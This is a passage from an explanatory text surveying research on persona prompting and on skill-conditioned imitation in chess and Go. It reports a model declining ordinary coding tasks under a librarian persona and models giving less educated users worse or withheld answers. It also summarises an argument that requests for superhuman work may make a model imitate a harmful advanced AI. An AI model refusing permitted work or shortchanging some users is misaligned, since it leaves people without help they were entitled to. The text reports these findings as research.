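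The Professor Smith prompt comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). They tested the largest GPT-3 model on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and judged by hand whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. They found that 20.4% of its answers were true with the ordinary prompt, well below the 38% that Andreas reports.

| Prompt | True | True and informative |
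|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-and-answer prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| No prompt except the question | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post answering a reader's question | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The Professor Smith prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and Lin and colleagues counted that reply as true. About 37% of answers under this prompt were true but uninformative, compared with 2% under the ordinary prompt, so abstaining accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gain in truthfulness. The professor prompt produced slightly fewer answers that were both true and informative than using no prompt did.

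The ordinary prompt was also at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had used it to filter candidate questions, dropping many that GPT-3 consistently got right. On the 380 questions they added without this filter, the professor prompt still scored about twice as high for truth. The conspiracy theorist prompt lowered both measures, but its three sample answers changed what the simulated author believed, not just how skilled it was said to be.

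*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea for post-trained models. For each request, GPT-3.5 first wrote a paragraph describing the ideal expert, guided by three examples. It then answered the request with that paragraph in the prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer better 23%.

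This measures GPT-4's preferences, which may reflect style and length as well as correctness. The expert answers averaged 138 words, against 108 for ordinary ones, and automated judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The persona paragraph also in effect outlined the answer, as well as claiming expertise. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, it described a physicist who understood subatomic particles, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer then covered those forces, which the ordinary answer had left out.

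*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried the method on reasoning tests with known answers. Accuracy rose by 1% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). This is compatible with the earlier result, since a judge can prefer an answer that is no more correct than the alternative.

None of these early experiments shows that telling a model that it is skilled makes it much more accurate. Personas appear to have become less helpful since then, but part of that decline comes from better measurement.

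### Questions with known answers

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of how expert personas affect accuracy. It covered nine post-trained models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Some personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". Another model wrote other personas for each question at three levels of detail, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization.

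Expert personas either raised accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with personas at the middle level of detail, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with the narrowest experts got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models, the fixed personas had no significant average effect, while the two more detailed kinds of expert produced small but significant gains. Each step up in specialization raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

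When a persona is written for the question, that gain may come from a hint in the persona rather than from the claim of skill. For example, "Expert in the properties of the ceiling function" names the relevant mathematics, much as the tag "number theory" did for AlphaCode.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the model details that should not matter, either one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. This overstates the typical effect because they used the worst-performing name or colour on each task, and the lowest of twelve noisy scores will usually be below average. But names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average. So if adding an expert persona changes accuracy by a few points, an experimenter can't assume that the expertise caused the change.

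*Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reached a similar conclusion on harder material. It tested six models on graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in the question's subject did not significantly change accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found instead that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. It fell in all four subject groups.

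Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' published examples come from models with about seven billion parameters, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models made better use of personas written for the question. The type of training also matters, since in Hu and colleagues' comparison of six models, those trained more heavily to obey system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) lost more accuracy on MMLU. None of these studies found the large, general rise in accuracy that the popular advice implies.

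### Advice, explanations and writing

Results look better for personas when a judge grades the whole answer. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories, with a language model grading each answer out of 10. Long expert personas raised the score in five categories: extracting information from a text (+0.65), science and engineering (+0.60), reasoning (+0.40), writing, and role-play. Scores fell for coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10).

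Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone. Without a persona, a model's email to a supervisor scored 7. With a writing persona, the email had a subject line and a numbered list of points for feedback, and it scored 9. They attribute the losses to poorer recall of facts and weaker logic. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, a model with no persona correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9. With a mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

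Reasoning is also among the categories that improved, so the split between form and knowledge isn't entirely neat. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so one failure as bad as the dice problem could shift a model's category average by up to 0.75 points.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,140 questions covering 38 professional roles. GPT-4o mini answered each question under several conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with the condition hidden.

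| Condition | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role selected to fit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because selecting a role made the answers deeper but less clear. Accuracy, the quality closest to competence, hardly changed. Answers with a selected role were also longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. They scored slightly higher than answers with no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44).

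Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without. They added the same checkable rules to both, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. Including the role raised judged depth of expertise by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen models and by 7.7 points in GPT-5.4, but did not raise it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains remained after correcting for length.

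However, all eight models followed the program-checked rules 17 to 30 percentage points less often when they had a role. In one example, a model with no role followed an instruction to write a hospital guideline on heart failure without commas. In the role of a cardiologist, it wrote a more expert guideline, but used commas and made up a reference. Overall, roles had less effect on invented details, changing average scores for avoiding them by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

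### Writing code

Code can be checked with automatic tests, which are a stricter measure than a judge's opinion. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) found that code generated with a persona in the prompt passed fewer tests than code generated without one, but was easier to maintain. As with the trade-off between depth and clarity, the persona changed the kind of work more than it improved it.

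Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, used richer personas. Each was a short biography, several paragraphs long, with no instructions about how to write code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted twelve programming tasks five times with each one. The table gives the average share of tests passed:

| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
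| Senior engineer who values structure | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Startup engineer who values brevity | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona improved the results, though the scores were so high that there was little room for improvement. The personas did change the style. The startup engineer made Opus's answers 30% shorter, but his biography hinted at this by mentioning that his code tended to be short.

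At least one study is a clear exception to the pattern of no gain. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 1,055 competition-style problems with 18 demographic personas. The model solved 36.7% with a neutral prompt and 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more with each persona. All 18 personas helped by a similar amount, so their specific details are unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the neutral prompt suited this model poorly, or adding any description made it work differently. If the experiment had included only a "senior engineer" persona, the same gain would have looked like a benefit of claimed skill.

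### Why a claim of expertise adds so little

One explanation is that post-training already makes the model perform well by default. In the earlier example, where experts wrote 20% of the code, a reliable "expert" label cut the bug rate from 24.4% to 2%. If post-training had the same effect as raising the experts' share to 95%, the bug rate without a label would be 3.4%, and the "expert" label could remove only 1.4 percentage points. A reliable "novice" label would raise the rate by 26.6 points, compared with 5.6 before.

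Some results fit this account. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven post-trained models school mathematics problems. Describing the model as a pupil who was excellent at mathematics changed no model's accuracy by more than 5.6 percentage points. But four of the seven already scored above 96% with no persona, so they could not have improved much. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to give the same persona to a base model and its post-trained version, on problems that are hard for both.

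A bare claim of expertise is also weak evidence of skill, because anyone can write "expert" above their work. In the original example, suppose the claim appeared twice as often above experts' code as above novices'. It would raise the probability that the author is an expert from 20% to only 33% and lower the bug rate from 24.4% to 20.7%, which is less than the effect of three clean functions.

Experiments have tested part of this idea by varying the expert's field. If a model used the claim as information about what the author knows, it should do better on physics questions when told it is a physicist than when told it is a historian. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that each step closer to the right field, from unrelated to neighbouring and from neighbouring to an exact match, improved performance by just 0.2 percentage points on average. The difference was not significant in most tasks.

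Hu and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model. Every persona improved the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra context helped, rather than the expertise. These results show that the field of the claimed expertise makes little difference. Nobody varied how believable the claim was, so the results don't show whether a more credible claim would work better.

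The remaining explanation is that a persona adds instructions that compete with the task. Cardiologists normally use commas when they write guidelines, so a model told to write like one without using commas has to meet two competing demands. Ji and colleagues provide the most direct test of any of the three explanations, because their paired first requests differed only in whether they assigned a role. Every model followed the rules less often when given one. Later turns were less tightly controlled, since the simulated user responded to what each version of the model had written.

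Competition between instructions is a less certain explanation for wrong answers to factual questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recall. They found that longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, but also brought larger gains in style and in refusing harmful requests. However, they did not look for such a mode inside the models, and a longer persona also adds more irrelevant text. Mentioning a favourite colour lowered accuracy too, although it gives the model no instruction to follow. Distraction could therefore cause some of the loss without any conflict between instructions.

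The idea that personas compete with the task has the best experimental support, but it explains why personas cause harm, not why they bring so little benefit. The most plausible reason for the small benefit is that the model's default skill is already high, though this explanation remains mostly untested.

### Claiming low skill

If a model's default performance is high, a persona should have more room to lower it than to raise it. Consistent with this, the Wharton report found that personas of a layperson, a young child and a toddler generally reduced accuracy, while expert personas had little effect.

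The reduction can be small. Luz de Araujo and colleagues described the model as having one of six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each additional level raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. Real people at the two ends would differ far more on university-level science questions. The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models usually rose with the level of education, while the Qwen models mostly showed no significant trend.

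Merely describing a pupil as weak in a prompt can have no effect. In preliminary trials, Senthil Kumar and colleagues found that one-sentence prompts describing a pupil as above or below average at mathematics produced identical outputs. They then wrote a detailed list of difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes. With this prompt, accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points in the smallest Llama model and by 4.6 in GPT-4 Turbo, but did not fall in OpenAI's o1. Because the prompt asked for mistakes, a lower score shows that the model followed an instruction, but not necessarily that it represented what a weak pupil would know. A later section discusses further problems of this kind with personas of schoolchildren.

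A persona can also lower a score by leading the model to decline the task. The librarian's biography contained nothing about programming, yet 55 of Opus's 60 answers included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 passed about 84% of the tests on average, not far below the usual 92%, and nearly three-quarters of the fall came from declining the task. GPT-5.5 never declined for this reason and scored almost as well as it did without a persona.

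Salomon and colleagues included the librarian persona as a control and noticed the refusals only afterwards, so this part of their study is exploratory. It still shows why an average score can mislead. Opus was no less able to program in this condition, and the code it agreed to write was mostly good. A real librarian who tried the same tasks would have written many more programs that failed.

### The skill of the user

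A prompt can also state the skill of the person asking. A user who writes "I am a beginner" is asking for help that a beginner can use, which may take as much skill to give as any other answer, or more. This differs from "You are a beginner", which is an instruction to play someone with little skill.

With Codex, the code in the prompt and the code that followed had the same presumed author. In a conversation with an assistant, buggy code pasted by the user is evidence about the user rather than the assistant. A well-trained assistant should explain more and assume less knowledge, but its own code should still work.

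Some systems use this inference deliberately. *ExPerT* (2026) describes one that estimates a user's expertise from typing behaviour and the wording of each query, and adjusts the level of its explanation to match. When a user asks how a computer schedules its tasks, the system gives an intermediate user a classification of scheduling policies that also applies to unfamiliar systems, and gives an expert a more formal and complete treatment. Nothing in this design calls for less accurate answers to beginners.

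*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models tested performed worse to some extent for users with less education or weaker English. The effect was strongest for people in both groups, and Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The paper suggests that post-training may be partly responsible. Human raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model may learn to give less knowledgeable users less accurate answers.

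Another possible cause follows from the mixture formula. In ordinary text, beginners often talk to other beginners, so a question that seems to come from a beginner is weak evidence that the reply will be unskilled. A model that kept this association from its base training would give worse answers to beginners even if no one had assigned it a persona. The two causes would be hard to tell apart from the answers alone, but only the second could affect a base model that had never received human ratings.

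## Allie and ChessFormer: how strongly an imitator of human players can play

A high chess rating is better evidence of skill than a claim of expertise in a prompt, because a player has to win games to get it. Online archives record both players' ratings with every game, so a model can learn from millions of examples how play changes with skill. An experimenter can then ask the model to play at a particular rating and measure its actual strength on the same scale.

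A rating also reflects many games, so luck affects it much less than it affects the single-episode returns that the Decision Transformer learns from.

### What a rating measures

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, computed from results against rated opponents. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

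Equally rated players should each score 50%. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91%. A player's rating rises after a better result than predicted and falls after a worse one. Lichess, the website that supplied the chess games in this section, uses a variant called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

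Chess ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best professionals. A player rated 2500 on Lichess is rated higher than 99.6% of players there. Ratings from different groups of players are not interchangeable, so 2500 on Lichess need not mean the same skill as 2500 in tournament chess.

A *performance rating* measures how well someone played in a particular set of games. It starts from the opponents' average rating and adds or subtracts points according to the score. In the International Chess Federation's table, a score of 50% adds nothing and 75% adds 193 points, so someone who scores 75% against 1500-rated opponents has a performance rating of 1693.

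### Allie's games against people

Allie is a chess program designed to give players of any level an even game. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained its 355-million-parameter transformer on 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Blitz usually gives each player three to five minutes for all their moves. Most players on the site are fairly weak, so the researchers sampled the games to give each rating band roughly equal weight.

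The network reads a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one. It also predicts how long a person would think about the move and who will win. Before the first move come two tokens that encode the players' ratings. A separate token for every rating would have appeared in few games, and the network would have had to discover for itself that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues instead trained one "weak" token, representing 500, and one "strong" token, representing 3000. They encoded a rating k as a blend of the two:

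e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A request for 1100 is thus 76% weak and 24% strong, and a request for 2500 is 20% weak and 80% strong.

They then had several versions play on Lichess, for a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people. For comparison they included Maia, an earlier set of nine networks, each trained on players in a different rating band, and used the network closest to the opponent's level. The table gives each system's performance rating against players near the two ends of the range:

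| System | How it chose moves | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Network nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, plain | Set to the opponent's rating, sampled at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | Always set to 2500, always took the most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | Plain version plus 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 |
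| Allie, adaptive search | Plain version plus 50 simulations per move on average | 1196 | 2528 |

Plain Allie's performance rating was only 34 points off the requested rating at the lower end, but 364 points below it at the upper end. Raising the requested rating by 1,400 points therefore raised the performance rating by about 1,000. Plain Allie scored 11.1% against opponents rated above 2400.

These figures have a sizeable margin of error. If the games were spread evenly over the five systems and eight rating bands, each combination had fewer than 200 games, which leaves a performance rating uncertain by about 50 points even against evenly matched opponents. The 1799 in the third row is less certain than that, because it corresponds to a score of about 98%, where a few more losses would change the estimate a lot. This uncertainty probably helps explain why the same version, with the same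 setting, has performance ratings 461 points apart against weak and strong opponents.

### What search adds

The last two versions use Monte Carlo tree search, a standard way for a game program to look ahead. Each simulation follows a line of likely moves from the current position, and the network estimates who would win from the position at the end of that line. The program uses that estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. Later simulations concentrate on the moves that look best, while the network's predictions keep the search close to moves that people would consider.

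The adaptive version runs more simulations in positions where the network predicts a person would think longer. If the average predicted thinking time were four seconds, for example, a position predicted to take twelve seconds would get 150 simulations and one predicted to take one second would get about 12. The adaptive version performed 210 points better against 2500-rated players than the fixed-search version, with the same average amount of computation.

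Search adds computation before each move without changing the requested rating or the network's weights, so it is not a form of conditioning. The gain of almost 400 points over plain Allie shows that the network's knowledge of chess, learned entirely from people's games, could support much stronger play than conditioning alone produced. Search also made Allie match the strength of weak players slightly less closely, raising its performance against them from 1134 to 1196.

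### Why the strong setting falls short

Part of the shortfall comes from random sampling. At temperature 1, the program occasionally plays a move that the network gave a very low probability, and one such move can lose a game. Suppose a strong player blunders on 0.5% of moves and the imitation on 2%. Over 40 moves, the player blunders at least once in 18% of games and the imitation in 55%. A strong opponent will usually punish a blunder that a weak one may miss. One Lichess player rated 2038 reported that Allie had lost a piece for no apparent reason, in what looked more like a bad sacrifice than a missed tactic.

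The version that always plays the most likely move removes this randomness. Against 2500-rated players, it had the same target rating as plain Allie and performed 124 points better, which makes up about a third of the shortfall. The other 240 points must come from the quality of the moves the network ranks first.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues attribute that part to the lack of search, since a network that makes only one pass per move has to predict the result of a strong player's calculation without carrying it out. Their move-prediction results partly support this. Adding search made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above, but it raised accuracy over all players only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

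Later work suggests that a single forward pass can capture more of strong play than Allie's results imply. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a 79-million-parameter successor to Maia. Despite the paper's title, Maia-3 is unrelated to the 2024 ChessFormer models described below. It represents the board as 64 squares, whereas Allie must infer the position from the list of moves. On Allie's test set, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves without search, more than Allie did with search. Its advantage over earlier search-free models grew with the players' ratings, reaching as much as five percentage points for very strong players.

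Monroe and colleagues attribute this pattern to two sources of error. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so even an excellent model can't predict many more than half of them. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn, so a better model has more room to improve. In their tests, a larger network helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones. Showing the network the previous seven positions helped most with weak players, probably because recent moves carry information about a player's skill or style that the explicit label doesn't.

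A network can play strong chess in a single pass, without search. Both papers mention one by Ruoss and colleagues that reached grandmaster strength this way after training on a powerful chess engine's evaluations. An engine's evaluation measures how good a position is, whereas a record of a human game shows only which moves the players chose and who won. The difficulty therefore seems to come at least as much from learning strong play from human games as from playing without search.

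Monroe and colleagues did not have Maia-3 play against people, so its actual playing strength at a setting of 2500 is unknown. Better move prediction doesn't guarantee much stronger play. Allie's search raised overall prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but added almost 400 rating points against the strongest opponents, presumably because a few decisive moves matter so much.

### The same gap in Go

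A second test is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In July 2024, its developers released an additional network trained to predict the moves of human players at a requested rank. Amateur Go ranks run from about 20 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests that developers could also use the network to estimate a player's rank from their moves.

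KataGo's user guide, *Analysis Engine*, recommends a single pass through the network and sampling at temperature 1 to match players of a given rank most closely. This should work up to the middle or high dan ranks, where the network may start to fall short and need some search. The release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" ("reading" is the Go term for calculating ahead). Zhang, Jacob and colleagues give the same explanation for Allie. The guide also warns that even a little search will make an imitation of a weak player too strong, because search solves tactical problems that such a player would miss.

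In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested the network against three Go programs of roughly known rank. They set the network to each opponent's rank and played 200 games with each way of choosing moves. If the network's strength exactly matched its opponent's, it would win half of its games.

| Requested rank | Wins when sampling at temperature 1 | Wins when playing the likeliest move |
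|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 kyu | 38.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 dan | 24.5% | 96.0% |

Plain sampling was too weak at all three ranks, even though they are well below the level where problems should start according to the guide. But the opponents were programs whose ranks came from a different server, so part of the gap could reflect a difference in rating scales.

That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two columns. With the same network, request and opponent, changing only how the program picked from the predicted moves shifted its strength by the equivalent of about 430 to 750 Elo points. Hsueh and Ikeda got close to an even match by raising each probability to a power slightly above 1, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature slightly. The powers that came closest were 1.2 for 8 kyu, 1.05 for 3 kyu and 1.2 for 2 dan, with no clear pattern across ranks. Users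 who want a particular strength may therefore have to adjust the temperature separately for each rank.

The network also played further from the opponent's last move than people do. Correcting this made its predictions more accurate at every rank tested, by up to 6.8 percentage points. Again, playing strength changed little, and the win rate under plain sampling moved by less than five points.

### ChessFormer: a majority vote among weak players

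The most likely move can be much better than a sampled one because it combines the judgement of many players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied this with a group of chess models called ChessFormer in *Transcendence*, the source of the earlier argument that an imitator cannot beat its best author. They gave the models no ratings, so a user could not request a level of skill. Instead, they controlled skill through the training data. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500.

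Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. It was not given a board or a list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to write a legal move five times in a row. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimated its rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely continuation, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That is about 500 and 200 points above the strongest players in their training data. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed those players. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the strongest players in its data at any temperature.

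The result at temperature 1 is what that argument predicts, because a perfect imitator's expected score is an average of the players' own. Always taking the likeliest move breaks the link with this average. Suppose that three players each face the same three positions, and that each position has one good move:

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator near temperature 0 |
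|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses a knight | Good move | Good move | Good move 2/3 of the time | Good move |
| 2 | Good move | Loses a rook | Good move | Good move 2/3 of the time | Good move |
| 3 | Good move | Good move | Misses checkmate | Good move 2/3 of the time | Good move |

Each of the three players gets two of the three positions right, and the imitator also averages two at temperature 1. Near temperature 0 it gets all three right, because it picks the most common move, and in each position two of the three players choose the right one.

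This works only if the players make different mistakes. If A and B make the same mistake in a fourth position and only C plays the good move, the imitator plays the good move a third of the time at temperature 1 and never near temperature 0. But the good move doesn't need a majority. If 40% of players choose it and the rest divide evenly among three bad moves, it is still the most common. The mistakes can even come from a single player if they are random, since that player's usual move is then the right one.

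Lowering the temperature helped ChessFormer mostly in a small number of positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

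They think that the third model failed to surpass its data because stronger players make less varied mistakes. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who often slips, but nearly all 1500-rated players share gaps in their understanding of chess, so more than carelessness separates them from 2000-rated players. They checked this by measuring how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred over 100 times. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500.

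This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only three datasets, and mostly openings and endgames, since almost every position in the middle of a game is unique. The two successful models also levelled off at about the same strength, so a simpler explanation may be that a network of this size could get no stronger by learning from game notation. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

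When asked to play at 2500, Allie reached only 2260 even when it chose the most likely move, which fits the idea that stronger players' mistakes are less varied. In Go, switching to the most likely move took KataGo's network from well below the requested amateur rank to well above it. A low temperature therefore seems to help most when the imitated players are of modest strength. It also makes the requested rating less meaningful, because a model imitating a weak player stops making many of the mistakes that kept that player weak.

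### Asking for an author better than any in the data

Allie's formula can produce a token for any rating, including those no person has reached. A request for 3500 gives γ = −0.2, so the result is 1.2 times the strong token minus 0.2 times the weak one. Maia-3's scale already extends to 5000. But the training data contains no games by 3500-rated people, so the network would have to extrapolate, as the Decision Transformer did with targets above its data in Seaquest. The shortfall at 2500 gives little reason to expect superhuman play.

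*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) gives one example of what can happen when a requested rating is below the training range. It added a language model to a strong chess network, whose weights stayed fixed, so that users could ask for a rating in words. Lichess ratings in the training data never fell below 600. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below that, the predicted moves drifted back towards stronger play instead of continuing to weaken. They attribute this to the model defaulting to the strong network's play when the training data contain little information about the request.

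Language models raise a further problem, because a user can describe an impossibly good author in words. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses such requests by treating a language model as a predictor of what text would appear under stated conditions. If a prompt calls for a brilliant piece of research, the prediction depends on what could most plausibly have produced it. A human is the most plausible source of work at the level of a good human researcher, but work far beyond human ability is more likely to come from an advanced AI system, and the model will then predict what such a system would write.

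Bayes' rule shows how abruptly the likely author can change. Suppose that a predictor expects 10,000 human-written papers for every one by an advanced AI:

| Quality requested | Share of human papers this good | Share of AI papers this good | Probability that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% |
| Almost beyond human ability | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 91% |

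Hubinger and colleagues consider this a safety problem because the AI system that the model imitates might have harmful aims that its text could reflect. They recommend asking for work that people could plausibly have produced, perhaps with many researchers or a lot of time, and adding context that makes a human author likely. Within those limits, they consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model.

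Their argument assumes a predictor that can both recognise and write superhuman work. Allie falls short of producing even strong human play. A model asked for superhuman work may likewise produce only its best attempt.

The wording of the request can also suggest a much less capable author. Most texts that introduce someone as the greatest mathematician of all time are fiction, praise or jokes by people of ordinary mathematical ability. If only one such introduction in a hundred precedes exceptional mathematics, a good predictor will usually continue with something ordinary. A sample of excellent work would be stronger evidence, but the user would already need to have one.

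Later research on transcendence complicates the choice between a human and an AI author. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. Two of them, cancelling out independent errors and drawing on each specialist's best subject, are covered above. In the third, *skill generalization*, the model learns to combine facts that different experts know. They argue that this happens because networks tend towards simple solutions, and learning a general rule is simpler than memorising each expert separately once the data contain enough varied wording and enough examples of combined knowledge.

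None of these routes depends on asking the model for a superhuman author. Without any label, ChessFormer played better than the best player it learned from, and it did so by blending the play of ordinary players rather than predicting how an extraordinary one would play. A model can therefore be somewhat superhuman without imitating an advanced AI, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues' argument about the most likely author doesn't cover.

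Abreu and colleagues say, however, that their framework does not include *skill discovery*, in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Neither paper tested Hubinger and colleagues' prediction about prompts that ask for a superhuman author.

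Chess programs became superhuman by creating better authors to imitate. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, starts with a random network and plays against itself using search. Search finds better moves than the network's first choices, the network learns to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. Monroe and colleagues trained a larger network on games from one such run, and it became stronger than the network that had generated them. The ceiling on imitation still held, because the author of those games was the smaller network together with a search of 600 positions per move.

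## Maia-2: what a chess model keeps when it plays as a beginner

A chess model set to a beginner's rating plays worse moves, but you can't tell from the moves alone whether the network has less information about the position than it has at a higher setting, or has the same information and makes less use of it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by examining the internals of Maia-2, a successor to the Maia networks that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compared with Allie.

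They call the loss of information *skill-dependent knowledge encoding*. On this account, a low rating makes the network represent important facts, such as a threat to its queen, less reliably. They call the alternative *skill-dependent knowledge externalization*. In this case, the network represents the threat equally well at every rating, but the threat influences its move less when the rating is low.

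### How a rating enters the network

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2 to predict people's moves in 169 million rapid (slower than blitz) games on Lichess. Maia-2 has 23 million parameters and sorts ratings into 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above. Unlike Allie, it learns a separate list of 128 numbers for each category. They chose categories because the way people play does not change in proportion to their rating.

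The network processes a position in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the board into eight maps of features. It has no access to the ratings.
2. Two transformer blocks combine these features using attention. The ratings of the player and the opponent enter here and shift the attention weights.
3. An output layer converts the result, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a score for every possible move. This layer is the same at all ratings.

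Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. Jiao and colleagues always set both ratings to the same value.

### A million blunders that a higher rating corrects

In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the player can give checkmate in one move. Maia-2 gave that move a probability of 0.22 at a rating of 1100 and 0.45 at 1900, and it was the network's first choice from 1500 upwards. Jiao and colleagues searched Lichess games for similar positions, where Maia-2 picks a wrong move at low rating settings but always picks the best one above some setting. They found 2.28 million and kept the 1,147,280 in which the move at the lowest setting was a blunder, meaning that it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move.

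Because of this selection, Maia-2 gets every position wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. Its accuracy on these positions therefore doesn't measure how well it usually plays as a beginner. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 switched from a wrong move to the best one in about 22% of the positions they tested, so the selected positions aren't typical.

### Reading facts from the network's state

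A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal state. In this study, it multiplies each of 1,024 numbers from that state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. The experimenter fits the weights on positions with known answers, then tests the probe on new ones. If a low rating removed information from the internal state, probes should be less accurate at low ratings.

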